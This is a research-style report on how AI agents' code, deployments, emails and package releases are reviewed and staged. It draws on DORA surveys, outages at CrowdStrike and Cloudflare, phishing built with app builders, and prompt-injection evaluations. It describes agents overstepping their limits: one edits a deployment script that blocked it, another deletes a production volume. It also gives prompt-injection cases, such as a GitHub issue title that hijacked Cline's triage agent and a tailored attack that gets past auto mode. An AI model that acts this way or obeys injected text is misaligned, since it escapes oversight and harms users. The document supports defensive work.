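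In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with how fast agents write code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably careful with permission prompts. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

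*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub repositories. It found no recorded review for 61%, and AI tools were the only reviewers for most of the rest. A person took part in reviewing about 16% of all the pull requests.

Differences between projects explain much of the apparent neglect of agents' pull requests. In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% on people's. The remaining comments include brief ones such as "thanks", so even these figures overstate how much close reading took place.

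Studies differ on whether agents' pull requests receive fewer review comments than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than people's, though the overall difference was very small. Review is hard to measure partly because it is unclear who counts as a reviewer. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task is a reviewer, and that developer may read the code without leaving a comment.

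The number of comments is also a poor measure of whether reviewers find the serious faults. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) concludes that reviewers often miss recurring security weaknesses in the changes they merge while rejecting others for minor issues. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that people accepted or rejected without discussion. It found that a change's effect on security vulnerabilities had no influence on whether people accepted it, but 98.5% of the changes left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, so reviewers had few chances to get this wrong.

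A second model can also review finished code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI agents on 265 code changes known to introduce a security flaw. An agent running xAI's Grok 4.6 found the flaw in 78.1% of the changes, and in 91.3% of the changes at least one agent found it. The 91.3% figure is optimistic for everyday use, because someone would have to read every agent's report and work out which findings were right.

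Seeing the result of a command helps automated reviewers as well. The command `make clean` deletes whatever a project's build file lists, which could be temporary files in one project and source code in another. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell which. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox, records its effects and shows the record to a reviewing model. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

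Caper is a form of staging for single commands in which a model controls the release step. It was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. One of those was auto mode, though with an OpenAI model as its classifier. Caper blocked only 1% of 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

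Caper works only when an action's effects stay inside the sandbox, so it cuts off the network during the trial run. The reviewer of an email or an order has to judge a draft or a filled shopping basket instead of the result.

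## What software deployment practice shows

Caper shows a reviewer what a command does, but only inside a sandbox. Many software teams release a change to a few real users first and watch what happens before releasing it to everyone else. This can reveal faults that reviewers didn't predict from reading the code, which matters if reviewers miss as many as they seem to.

Releasing a change gradually is a form of publishing, because it affects outsiders from the start. But a mistake can reach fewer people before somebody stops it than in ordinary publishing.

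### From finished code to every user

Continuous deployment means releasing many small changes, each as soon as it is ready. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works at Facebook and at OANDA, a currency trading company. The developer who writes a change also writes automated tests, which check that the software produces the expected results. A colleague reviews the code. A release team checks that the new version builds and installs properly, and can send it back. Neither firm has a separate testing department. The developer decides when the change is ready and must be available to fix it if it fails.

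The change then reaches users in stages. At Facebook, employees and some outside users get it first. In a canary release, perhaps 1% of users get the new version while monitoring software checks for errors and delays. If these stay at normal levels, the share rises in steps to 100%; otherwise, everyone goes back to the old version.

A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off while the program is running. A team can install new code on every server with its flag off, then turn it on later for some or all users. This is a form of staging in which turning on the flag is the release step, and an agent could deploy code this way without changing what customers see. If the feature causes problems, the team turns the flag off. However, *An Empirical Study on Principles and Practices of Continuous Delivery and Deployment* (Schermann, Cito and Leitner, 2016), whose survey drew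 187 complete responses, found that using flags for partial rollouts makes software more complicated than developers want.

A canary can be worthwhile even where human review isn't. In the earlier example, deploying the pricing page at once carried an expected lasting loss of $10, and a $10 review prevented only half of it. Suppose the site instead shows each change to 1% of visitors first, and automated monitoring catches 80% of faults at that stage. The expected loss falls to about $2.08. But monitoring would catch far fewer than 80% of wrong prices, because a page that offers the product for $19 instead of $29 loads just as quickly and may even increase sales.

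### What DORA found about approval boards

In an older approach, people outside the team approve each significant change before it goes live. Many companies give this job to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who are supposed to stop risky releases.

The main evidence against such boards comes from surveys by DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now part of Google. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), DORA asked almost 1,000 people who work in or near software to estimate how often their teams release, how long they take to restore service after a failure, and what share of their changes cause a failure that needs fixing. DORA sorted the answers into four groups.

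| | Elite | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often they deploy | Several times a day | Once a day to once a week | Once a week to once a month | Once a month to once every six months |
| Time to restore service | Under an hour | Under a day | Under a day | A week to a month |
| Changes that fail | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |

The groups differ partly because DORA formed them from these same answers. Even so, DORA found neither a fast, unreliable group nor a slow, reliable one, and it should have found both if speed reduced reliability. Teams that released every few weeks reported the same range of failed changes as teams that released several times a day.

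Respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with a smaller share of failed changes. As quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the 2018 book *Accelerate* by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim had reached the same result on failures and had linked outside approval to slower delivery and recovery. The 2019 data fit DORA's explanation that extra approvals slow releases down, so changes pile up and go out in large batches, which are more likely to fail.

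In these surveys, people estimated their own teams' failure rates. DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so the sample leans towards teams that already know these methods. DORA also notes that organisations often add approvals after bad releases, so unreliable organisations could be more likely to have boards even if the boards did no harm. The figure of 2.6 sounds more drastic than it is, because low performers made up only 12% of the sample. If it compares simple proportions, at most about 31% of those with formal approval were low performers.

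Boards also seem to reject few changes. Team Topologies quotes a review of financial firms that found boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and that some had rejected none in 2019. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because teams may hold back weak changes they expect a board to refuse. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, also linked effective change management to automation and less manual approval, though both companies sell automation software.

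None of this supports releasing code that nobody has reviewed. Instead of a board, DORA recommends review by a colleague on the same team, together with automated tests. Teams can add hard limits, such as a check that rejects any change raising computing costs above a set amount. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, also advises teams to flag high-risk changes for closer scrutiny, because reviewers who must treat every change alike can't concentrate on the ones that need it. A developer who reads an agent's pull request is much more like the colleague than the board, so DORA's findings are not an argument against pull requests.

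### Seven years of deployments at Facebook

Savor and colleagues used company records instead of people's estimates. They examined more than a million code changes at Facebook between 2008 and 2014, and a database of over 4,750 failures that employees had graded by severity. In that period, the number of developers grew twentyfold and the codebase grew fiftyfold.

Critical failures increased very little as deployments became more frequent. On the trend lines, 10,000 extra deployments a month were associated with about 4 more critical failures, 13 more medium ones and 61 more minor ones. The changes were small, with a median of 33 lines. The release team didn't have to grow, because most of its work was automated.

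Facebook's developers also increasingly opted out of a slower default. A change went into the weekly release unless its developer chose the daily one, and over the years fewer and fewer changes went out weekly.

OANDA's experience allows a rough comparison of fast and slow releases of the same program. It licensed its trading software to several large banks, which did not allow continuous updates, so each of their releases contained thousands of changes. When a release failed, developers had trouble isolating the cause, and they resented fixing a version they had long since moved on from. Bugs that irritated the banks' customers went unfixed for months. The researchers report this from memory and give no counts.

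OANDA also had a serious failure, which cost it a significant amount of money within seconds. The automated tests had found the bug, but staff ignored the warning because the tests raised so many false alarms. Habituation evidently affects people who read test results, too. Senior managers wanted more approvals and a separate testing team. The engineers persuaded them to improve the tests instead, and to make the results part of every decision to deploy.

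Savor and colleagues claim only that continuous deployment didn't prevent Facebook from having a good reliability record, not that it caused that record. Several of them worked at the two firms they studied, Facebook and OANDA. OANDA kept no proper record of failures, so the reliability result is about Facebook alone.

### CrowdStrike sent one file to everybody

CrowdStrike's security software runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. On 19 July 2024, an update to the sensor's data crashed Windows computers around the world.

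CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. The company released new versions of its sensor to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It skipped those stages for data files that specified new kinds of attack for the sensor to look for, because it wanted to keep up with attackers. The faulty update was one of these files.

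CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a file that required the sensor to check 21 values when the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the 21st, it read memory outside its list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked files before release was also written for 21 values, so it approved the file. Four earlier files of this type had caused no trouble because they accepted anything as the 21st value, so the sensor never tried to read it.

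CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not restart the computers that had already crashed. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the accident.

The missing stage was a canary release. Crashes are easy to detect, so sending the file to 1% of customers first would probably have exposed the fault within minutes and spared nearly everyone else. CrowdStrike now tests every new file, sends it to a small group, and collects data on its effects during a waiting period before sending it to wider groups. Customers can also decide when and where to accept these files.

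### Cloudflare's fast route for settings

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On the morning of 5 December 2025, its engineers made two changes while trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The first change, released gradually, let Cloudflare's filter inspect larger requests. During that rollout, the engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so they switched it off through a configuration system that updates every server within seconds.

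Switching it off triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The 25-minute outage affected customers whose sites account for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves.

The second change had looked safer than the first. The engineers were following a standard procedure they had used several times before, and they did not recognise the risk. A company that reserves gradual rollout for risky changes relies on somebody to recognise which changes are risky.

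An outage on 18 November had a similar cause. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a file used to detect bots unexpectedly doubled in size and went to every machine, where it exceeded a limit and made the software fail. The trigger was a change to database permissions that Cloudflare was rolling out gradually. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and whether the new file was correct depended on which part of the database supplied the data. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors. Rolling out a change gradually gives little protection if its results go everywhere at once.

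Cloudflare already released new software in stages, beginning with employees and then free customers, and could reverse a bad release automatically. *Code Orange* (2025), its plan after the two outages, promised the same for configuration changes. *Code Orange* (2026), published in May, announced that most internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback.

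Both companies had good reason to have fast deployment routes, since security firms must respond quickly to attackers and a customer who gets protection an hour late may be harmed by the delay. But Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment, though often useful, is "rarely necessary".

### A clean-up program that deleted too much

Another Cloudflare outage is the closest of these cases to an accident with an agent, because a program did the damage without anyone asking it to. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new clean-up task for customers who use their own internet addresses with Cloudflare. The task was supposed to find and remove the blocks of addresses waiting for deletion. But its request left a value blank, so the server returned every customer's blocks, and the task began deleting them all.

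An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks had gone offline. The whole list would have taken more than three hours at that rate, so the engineer was able to stop it before the other three quarters went offline. By contrast, the agent at PocketOS deleted a production volume with a single request.

The damage took longer to repair than to cause. The incident lasted just over six hours, and engineers had to restore about 300 blocks by hand because the blocks' settings had also disappeared. Cloudflare had tested customers removing addresses, but not a program doing so by itself. It had written the task to replace a risky manual process, as part of its programme to prevent outages.

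Cloudflare plans to add a circuit breaker, which halts changes that happen too quickly or affect too much. A limit of 50 blocks, for example, would have stopped this task in a little over two minutes, with about 1% of the blocks offline. The service that an agent calls could set a similar limit on deletions. The limit would work without a check on whether each deletion was right, and a user who wanted to delete more could approve the rest.

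### AI use, speed and stability

AI tools appear to make software delivery faster but less stable. In 2024, DORA's surveys linked AI use to lower throughput and more instability. By 2025, according to RedMonk (2025), AI use was linked to higher throughput but still to more instability.

DORA now measures instability by the share of deployments that fail in production and the share that are unplanned bug fixes. It counts recovery time as part of throughput. Higher instability therefore means more failures and fixes, but not necessarily longer outages.

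Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that this pattern was no surprise, since teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as amplifying an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. On that view, a team with good tests and an easy rollback gains from writing code faster, while a team without them releases more faults. This is plausible, but a one-time survey of nearly 5,000 people can't show that AI caused either effect. The responses date from June and July 2025, and today's agents write better code and release more of it themselves, so the link could now be weaker or stronger.

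Cloudflare's new review rules are one way to deal with the extra code. Its engineers have turned lessons from past outages into short rules, one of which bans a programming shortcut that crashes the program instead of handling an error. AI reviewers check all of the company's code against the rules, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and a person must also review anything that seems to break one. Cloudflare says it wrote the rules because such lessons used to stay in senior engineers' heads or came to light only after an accident.

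Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped the code behind both 2025 outages. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence that the rules work, since Cloudflare wrote them with those outages in mind. The company gives no figures on how many faults the AI reviewers miss. Still, the rules focus people's attention on the changes most likely to cause trouble, as DORA recommends.

### Whether gradual rollout works for agents

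Gradual rollout depends on having many users, detecting problems quickly, and being able to revert the change. A deployment to a busy website can meet all three conditions, but much of what agents do cannot.

A canary release sends a new version to a small share of users first, so it needs enough users for failures to show up. Suppose a new version of a shop makes 5% of checkouts fail, and the shop sends 1% of its customers to that version. With 200,000 checkouts a day, about 100 will fail on the first day, or roughly four an hour. With 20 checkouts a day, the owner would wait 100 days on average to see one failure. Many of the sites people make with app builders are probably closer to the second shop. Their owners can use a preview and a rollback, but they would learn almost nothing from a canary. Deployment tools also take many engineers to build. Facebook had about 5% of its engineers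 working on them and OANDA about 15%, so a small company would need its web host to provide them.

Monitoring also detects crashes, errors and delays much better than faults in software that is otherwise working normally, as the apps that Red Access found exposing private data were. Software may also keep working normally when an agent makes a valid change to the wrong thing, which agents often did in UnderSpecBench when requests were vague. A company can add its own alerts for such faults, but somebody has to think of them beforehand. For example, an alert when the average order drops by more than 10% would probably catch the $19.

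| Action | Can it start with a few people? | When would a fault show? | Is there a way back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying to a busy website | Yes | Within minutes for a crash, much later for a wrong price | Usually a rollback |
| Deploying a small app | Not usefully | When the owner or a visitor notices | Usually a rollback |
| Changing live data | Sometimes, a few records at a time | Often when someone needs the data | Only with a good copy |
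| Publishing a package | Only if some users volunteer to try it early | Within hours or days | Very little once others have installed it |
| Emailing 4,000 customers | Yes, in batches | When someone replies | A correction |
| Emailing one person | No | When that person replies | A correction |
| Buying something | No | Often on delivery | A cancellation or refund, if the seller allows it |

The mailing to customers is a partial exception among messages, because the company could send it to 40 people and wait an hour before sending the rest. If one recipient in 50 would write back about a strange price, the chance of hearing from at least one of the 40 is about 55%. Honouring a wrong price for 40 people also costs much less than honouring it for 4,000. But customers who expect to pay $29 and see $19 may choose not to mention it, and sending to 40 people first doesn't help if the email reveals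 a secret.

Agents also produce more changes than people can comfortably read. If reviewing one of Stripe's 1,300 weekly agent-written pull requests takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes about 217 hours, or the full working week of five or six people. Automated stages work better at this volume, but if each change spends two hours with a small group of users, about 15 changes will be at that stage at any moment. When errors rise, the team has to work out which change is responsible. Releasing changes in bundles would make this harder, as OANDA's developers found with the banks.

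For deployments that reach many users, the evidence favours automated tests, gradual release and rollback over having a person approve every change. Approval boards were not associated with fewer failures in DORA's surveys, and a canary stage would probably have contained the crash caused by CrowdStrike's update, which had passed every earlier check. However, no experiment has compared boards with canaries, and this evidence doesn't show whether an agent's code can go out without any review. Facebook and OANDA had colleagues review changes and relied on skilled developers who understood their own code and answered for it when it failed. When an agent writes, approves and deploys a change by itself, neither the colleague nor the developer is involved. None of the surveys or company records described here cover that arrangement, or whether an agent should send a single email or place an order.

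Agents must also have no way to bypass gradual release. Cloudflare's engineers had a faster route and used it in good faith. An agent with access to both routes might choose the faster one to finish its task, much as GPT-6 Astra edited a deployment script that was blocking it. The host should enforce gradual release for settings and data as well as code, and the agent's credentials should not let it widen a rollout or turn off the monitoring. npm's stage-only tokens apply the same principle to packages.

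Even an enforced canary release offers little protection if an attacker has taken over the agent. Malicious code can steal passwords from the first 1% of users without causing any errors, so the monitoring software would then release it to everyone else.

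## How defaults affect deliberate misuse and hijacked agents

Staging and confirmation do almost nothing to stop users with bad intent, who will approve the release themselves. They can help when an attacker hijacks an agent, because the user doesn't share the attacker's goal and will usually refuse the action if they see it in time.

### Scam sites made with app builders

Criminals use app builders for phishing, in which a fake page collects passwords or card numbers. The security firm Proofpoint reported in *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* (August 2025) that it had detected tens of thousands of malicious Lovable URLs in emails every month since February. One campaign in February sent hundreds of thousands of messages to people at more than 5,000 organisations.

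Rubín, Kramár and Zíka (2025) studied 40 AI website builders for the security company Gen in *VibeScams*. Gen blocked about 140,000 malicious sites made with such builders between January and August 2025, or roughly 580 a day. Nearly half imitated the login pages of companies such as Microsoft, and about a quarter involved cryptocurrency. Another firm, Netcraft, counted 100,000 AI-generated sites imitating almost 200 brands, according to *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026).

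Despite these large numbers, most phishing probably still comes from elsewhere. APWG (2026), an industry group that collects phishing reports, counted 1,069,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2026, or about 11,750 a day. Gen's 580 a day is about 5% of that, though the counts cover different years and neither is complete. Results also depend heavily on what a firm looks for. Trend Micro counted fake captcha pages, which pretend to check that the visitor is human, and found 52 on Vercel, 43 on Lovable and 3 on Netlify.

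Using only free plans, Rubín's team had AI design convincing imitations of TikTok and two cryptocurrency exchanges, but the pages lacked the part that sends stolen passwords to the attacker. Earlier in 2025, Proofpoint had used Lovable to produce complete phishing sites with one or two prompts and no refusals. Lovable's agent also added deceptive wording of its own.

A scammer also needs somewhere to put the page, and built-in hosting provides a place at little or no cost, with an address that looks respectable. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) reports that many companies trust any address that ends in a well-known host's domain, and that visitors trust the host's valid security certificate. It also reports that phishing on free and cheap hosting accounts had grown again after falling the year before. *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026) adds that an attacker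 who loses a site on Vercel has no server to rebuild and can generate a replacement with a few prompts.

One default on Lovable did help the scammers, because anyone could copy a project made with a free account and only paying customers could make projects private. Proofpoint found a fake UPS site that collected card details, and other criminals could have copied it and changed the branding by typing a request. Lovable removed the site, and its decision in April 2026 to drop public projects should have made such copying harder.

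The platforms generally acted quickly when someone reported a site. Lovable took down a group of hundreds of phishing domains within a week, and Vercel restricted access to the sites that Okta, a login-software company, had found. But in May 2026, Axios reported that Red Access had found sites made with Lovable that imitated Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's.

### Checks that bind a dishonest user

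A check can stop a dishonest user only if someone else controls it, and for a public website that is usually the host. Lovable introduced two such checks in July 2025. One looks for malicious requests as users type them, and the other scans published projects every day. The next month, Andriushchenko (2025) reported in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* that Lovable was blocking about 1,000 projects a day, while its staff had removed over 300 sites in two weeks, or about 21 a day.

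Neither figure includes the malicious sites that nobody found, so the scanner may catch less than 98% of malicious projects. Some of the blocked projects may also have been legitimate, and several could have come from one scammer rewording the same request. Lovable has since added a detection engine from the security company Guardio, which scans every site as the user publishes it. Guardio says this prevents millions of harmful visits but gives no catch rate.

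A scan at publication can miss a site whose harmful part is hosted elsewhere. In many of the campaigns Proofpoint describes, the Lovable site showed only a captcha and then sent the visitor to a fake login page on another server. KELA, another security firm, found copies of a government login page that attackers had made with Lovable and put on their own lookalike domains. Lovable hosts sites for paying customers who connect a domain, so it could scan and remove these pages unless the attackers had moved the code to another host.

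The best measurements of what deters phishers come from the sale of domain names. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,474 domains that criminals registered for phishing and that appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. The researchers tried to open accounts with registrars, the companies that sell domains, to see which ones checked customers' details. They then estimated how each registrar practice related to the number of malicious domains, holding the other practices constant.

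| Registrar's practice | Associated difference in malicious domains |
|---|---|
| Lets software register domains or open accounts | 401% more |
| Includes free web hosting | 88% more |
| Takes a dollar off the price | 49% more |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Restricts who can register, for example by region or profession | 63% fewer |
| Checks an email address or phone number before the purchase | 70% fewer |
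| Removes malicious domains faster | Almost none |

These associations may not be causal. In the same analysis, registrars that offered free security certificates had 81% fewer malicious domains, even though free certificates should make phishing easier. Those registrars probably differ from the others in some way the analysis doesn't capture, and the same may be true of registrars that check phone numbers.

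The result for removal speed excludes the slowest cases because Nosyk and colleagues included only domains shut down within a month. Domains that the team did not report to registrars lasted an average of 61 minutes after appearing on a blocklist, which is long enough to steal some passwords. Quick removal still protects everyone who would have visited later, even if it doesn't persuade phishers to go elsewhere.

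A good check should deter criminals more than honest customers. Nosyk and colleagues compared the malicious domains with about 15,400 ordinary ones and found that restrictions on registration lowered the odds that a domain was malicious by about 19%. Free services seemed to attract both criminals and honest customers.

The 401% figure is the most relevant to agents. A registrar's interface for software lets a criminal buy domains in bulk without clicking through a website, and an app builder's interface for outside agents could let them create whole sites the same way. The size of the effect may be quite different, but a platform has good reason to set stricter limits on that interface. Netlify's "anonymous deploys" are a difficult case because if a site can go online before anyone logs in, there is no account to verify or suspend.

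Nosyk and colleagues did not measure delays for new accounts, but they found that some registrars treat established customers differently. One registrar blocked a new account from adding a domain containing a famous brand to its basket but allowed an older account to add it. GoDaddy later restricted parts of its API to customers with a minimum number of domains or a paid membership. The effect of that change on abuse is unknown.

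Checks on accounts also make scanning more effective. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of phishing sites and a scammer can simply try again. The scammer will need ten attempts, on average, for each site that gets online. At two minutes per attempt, that takes 20 minutes, and an agent could do it unattended. If the host closes the account after each failure and requires a new phone number for the next one, each successful site uses up ten numbers on average, while an honest user needs only one. A one-day wait before a new account can publish to strangers would inconvenience honest users more, but the couple with the wedding page could still show it to invited guests.

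Strict checks on one platform may send criminals to another. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research showing that spammers switched to other domains after China's .cn registry tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Criminals blocked by an app builder could also switch, since Okta found public copies of v0 that anyone could download. A host's checks probably reduce phishing on its own service more than they reduce phishing overall.

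### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

When an agent is hijacked, the user wants the safeguards to work. The agent may ignore the attacker's text, and if it doesn't, a reviewing model may block what it tries to do. In July 2026, a company called Trajectory Labs tested both defences in Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results when it made auto mode the default.

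Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent came across hostile instructions while working, and ran each scenario ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The company had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not share the scenarios with Anthropic.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
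|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models, with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with full access | 19.03% |

The 0.09% in the second row is 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, if that row covers the same three models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Most of the protection came from the models themselves. Auto-review had more attacks to prevent, and with it, successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 137 of 720 to 42, a drop of 69%. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that Claude resists injected text than that Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's.

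Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the evaluation did not cover the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version could change the 5.83% figure. Both companies have released newer models since.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, even if every attempt were independent. The attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario will tend to end the same way. If each scenario is counted once, the upper limit is about 4%, and it applies only to attacks like those Trajectory Labs wrote.

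Other results from the summer are consistent with strong but incomplete resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though this result held only with auto mode on. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own figures from August for GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in web pages, files and similar material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly by a user.

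These percentages come from test environments and don't predict how often real attacks succeed. They matter more to an attacker than to any one user, because the same text can reach many agents. If 1,000 agents read a hostile page and 3.77% followed its instructions, the attacker would control about 38 of them.

Attackers can also keep looking until they find a method that works against a particular safeguard. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 27 August 2026) describes an attack by Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had earlier obtained Operator's prompt. Rehberger reports that the attack gets Claude Code to run a download without noticing a harmful file inside, and that it succeeds against auto mode 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code.

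Anthropic had published its result of zero less than three weeks earlier. The two findings are compatible because one comes from a fixed set of attacks and the other from a single attack that a specialist developed for this target. A company deciding what a hijacked agent should be able to release has to plan for attacks tailored to their target.

### An issue title that led to a package release

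In February 2026, injected text led to the release of an altered version of Cline, a coding agent that developers install from npm. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, traces the attack to the title of an issue, a report that anyone can file on a project's GitHub page. The Cline project used an AI agent to sort these reports. The agent followed the title as an instruction, which gave the attacker a way to obtain the token for publishing Cline on npm.

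OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the security advisory on the incident, records that someone used the token to publish the altered version of Cline at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. Anyone who installed that version also got an AI agent called OpenClaw. The security company Miggo's copy of the advisory adds that a corrected version appeared at 11:23 a.m. and that the maintainers deprecated the altered one at 11:30. Developers downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in those eight hours.

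Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. OpenClaw is not malicious, and the rest of the package was unchanged. But the attacker could have installed a program that stole passwords instead. Updating to the corrected version may not have removed OpenClaw, because it was a separate program.

The hijacked agent did not publish the package itself. The attacker needed only a token, because npm did not require a maintainer to approve the release. Endor Labs concluded from the package's records that the attacker had used a long-lived token to bypass the trusted publishing process that Cline's maintainers had set up. Cline has since revoked the token and now publishes through its build system with a credential that isn't stored.

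npm's staged publishing became generally available three months later. If Cline had been able to use it, and had stopped the old token from publishing directly, a maintainer would probably have found the unfamiliar release in the queue and rejected it. An even simpler precaution was available, since an agent that sorts reports from strangers has no need for any route to a release credential.

### When the agent can approve its own work

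A release step protects against a hijacked agent only if the agent can't complete it. After someone logs in to a website, their browser sends a credential with each later request, and the site accepts the request whether the user or an agent clicked. An agent working in that browser can press Approve as easily as it pressed Submit, and so can an attacker who controls the agent. The extra click may still prevent accidents, because an agent that follows its instructions will leave it to the user, but a hijacked agent no longer follows them.

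Staged publishing on npm requires a second factor for approval, so a hijacked agent can't complete a release if that factor is a phone or a security key on the maintainer's desk. The agent can still have a small public effect, because staging the first version of a new package publishes an empty placeholder under that package's name.

A second factor loses its value if the agent can access it. Some services send login codes by email, and an agent that manages the user's inbox may be able to read them. If the user types a code into a window the agent controls, the agent might use it to approve something else. A security key the user must touch is safer in both respects, provided the user knows what the touch will approve.

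The maintainer also needs a trustworthy description of the release they are approving. If the only description comes from the hijacked agent, it can present a malicious release as a routine update, and the maintainer may approve it without suspecting anything. npm's approval page shows each package's name, version and publisher, along with a checksum, a short code that changes if the archive changes. These details would expose a release the maintainer wasn't expecting. They would help much less if the agent hid malicious code in a release the maintainer had asked for, unless the maintainer downloaded and examined the archive.

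For the pricing email, a similar arrangement would send the full message and the number of recipients, taken directly from the mailing tool, to the manager's phone. The manager could approve the email there, while the agent's login would only let it save drafts. If an injected instruction had changed the message to ask customers for their card numbers, the manager would have a good chance of noticing.

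Approval by a second person adds protection when the first is careless, deceived or dishonest. npm requires the approver to be a maintainer with publishing rights, but its instructions don't require someone other than the person who staged the version. GitHub is stricter, because developers can't supply a required approval for work they requested from Copilot. An employee who wanted to use Copilot to slip harmful code into a product would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

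Requiring a second approver doesn't help against a fraudster on a public app builder, who can open a second account and approve their own fake bank site. The platform can't know that the approver is a different person without checking the identities behind both accounts.
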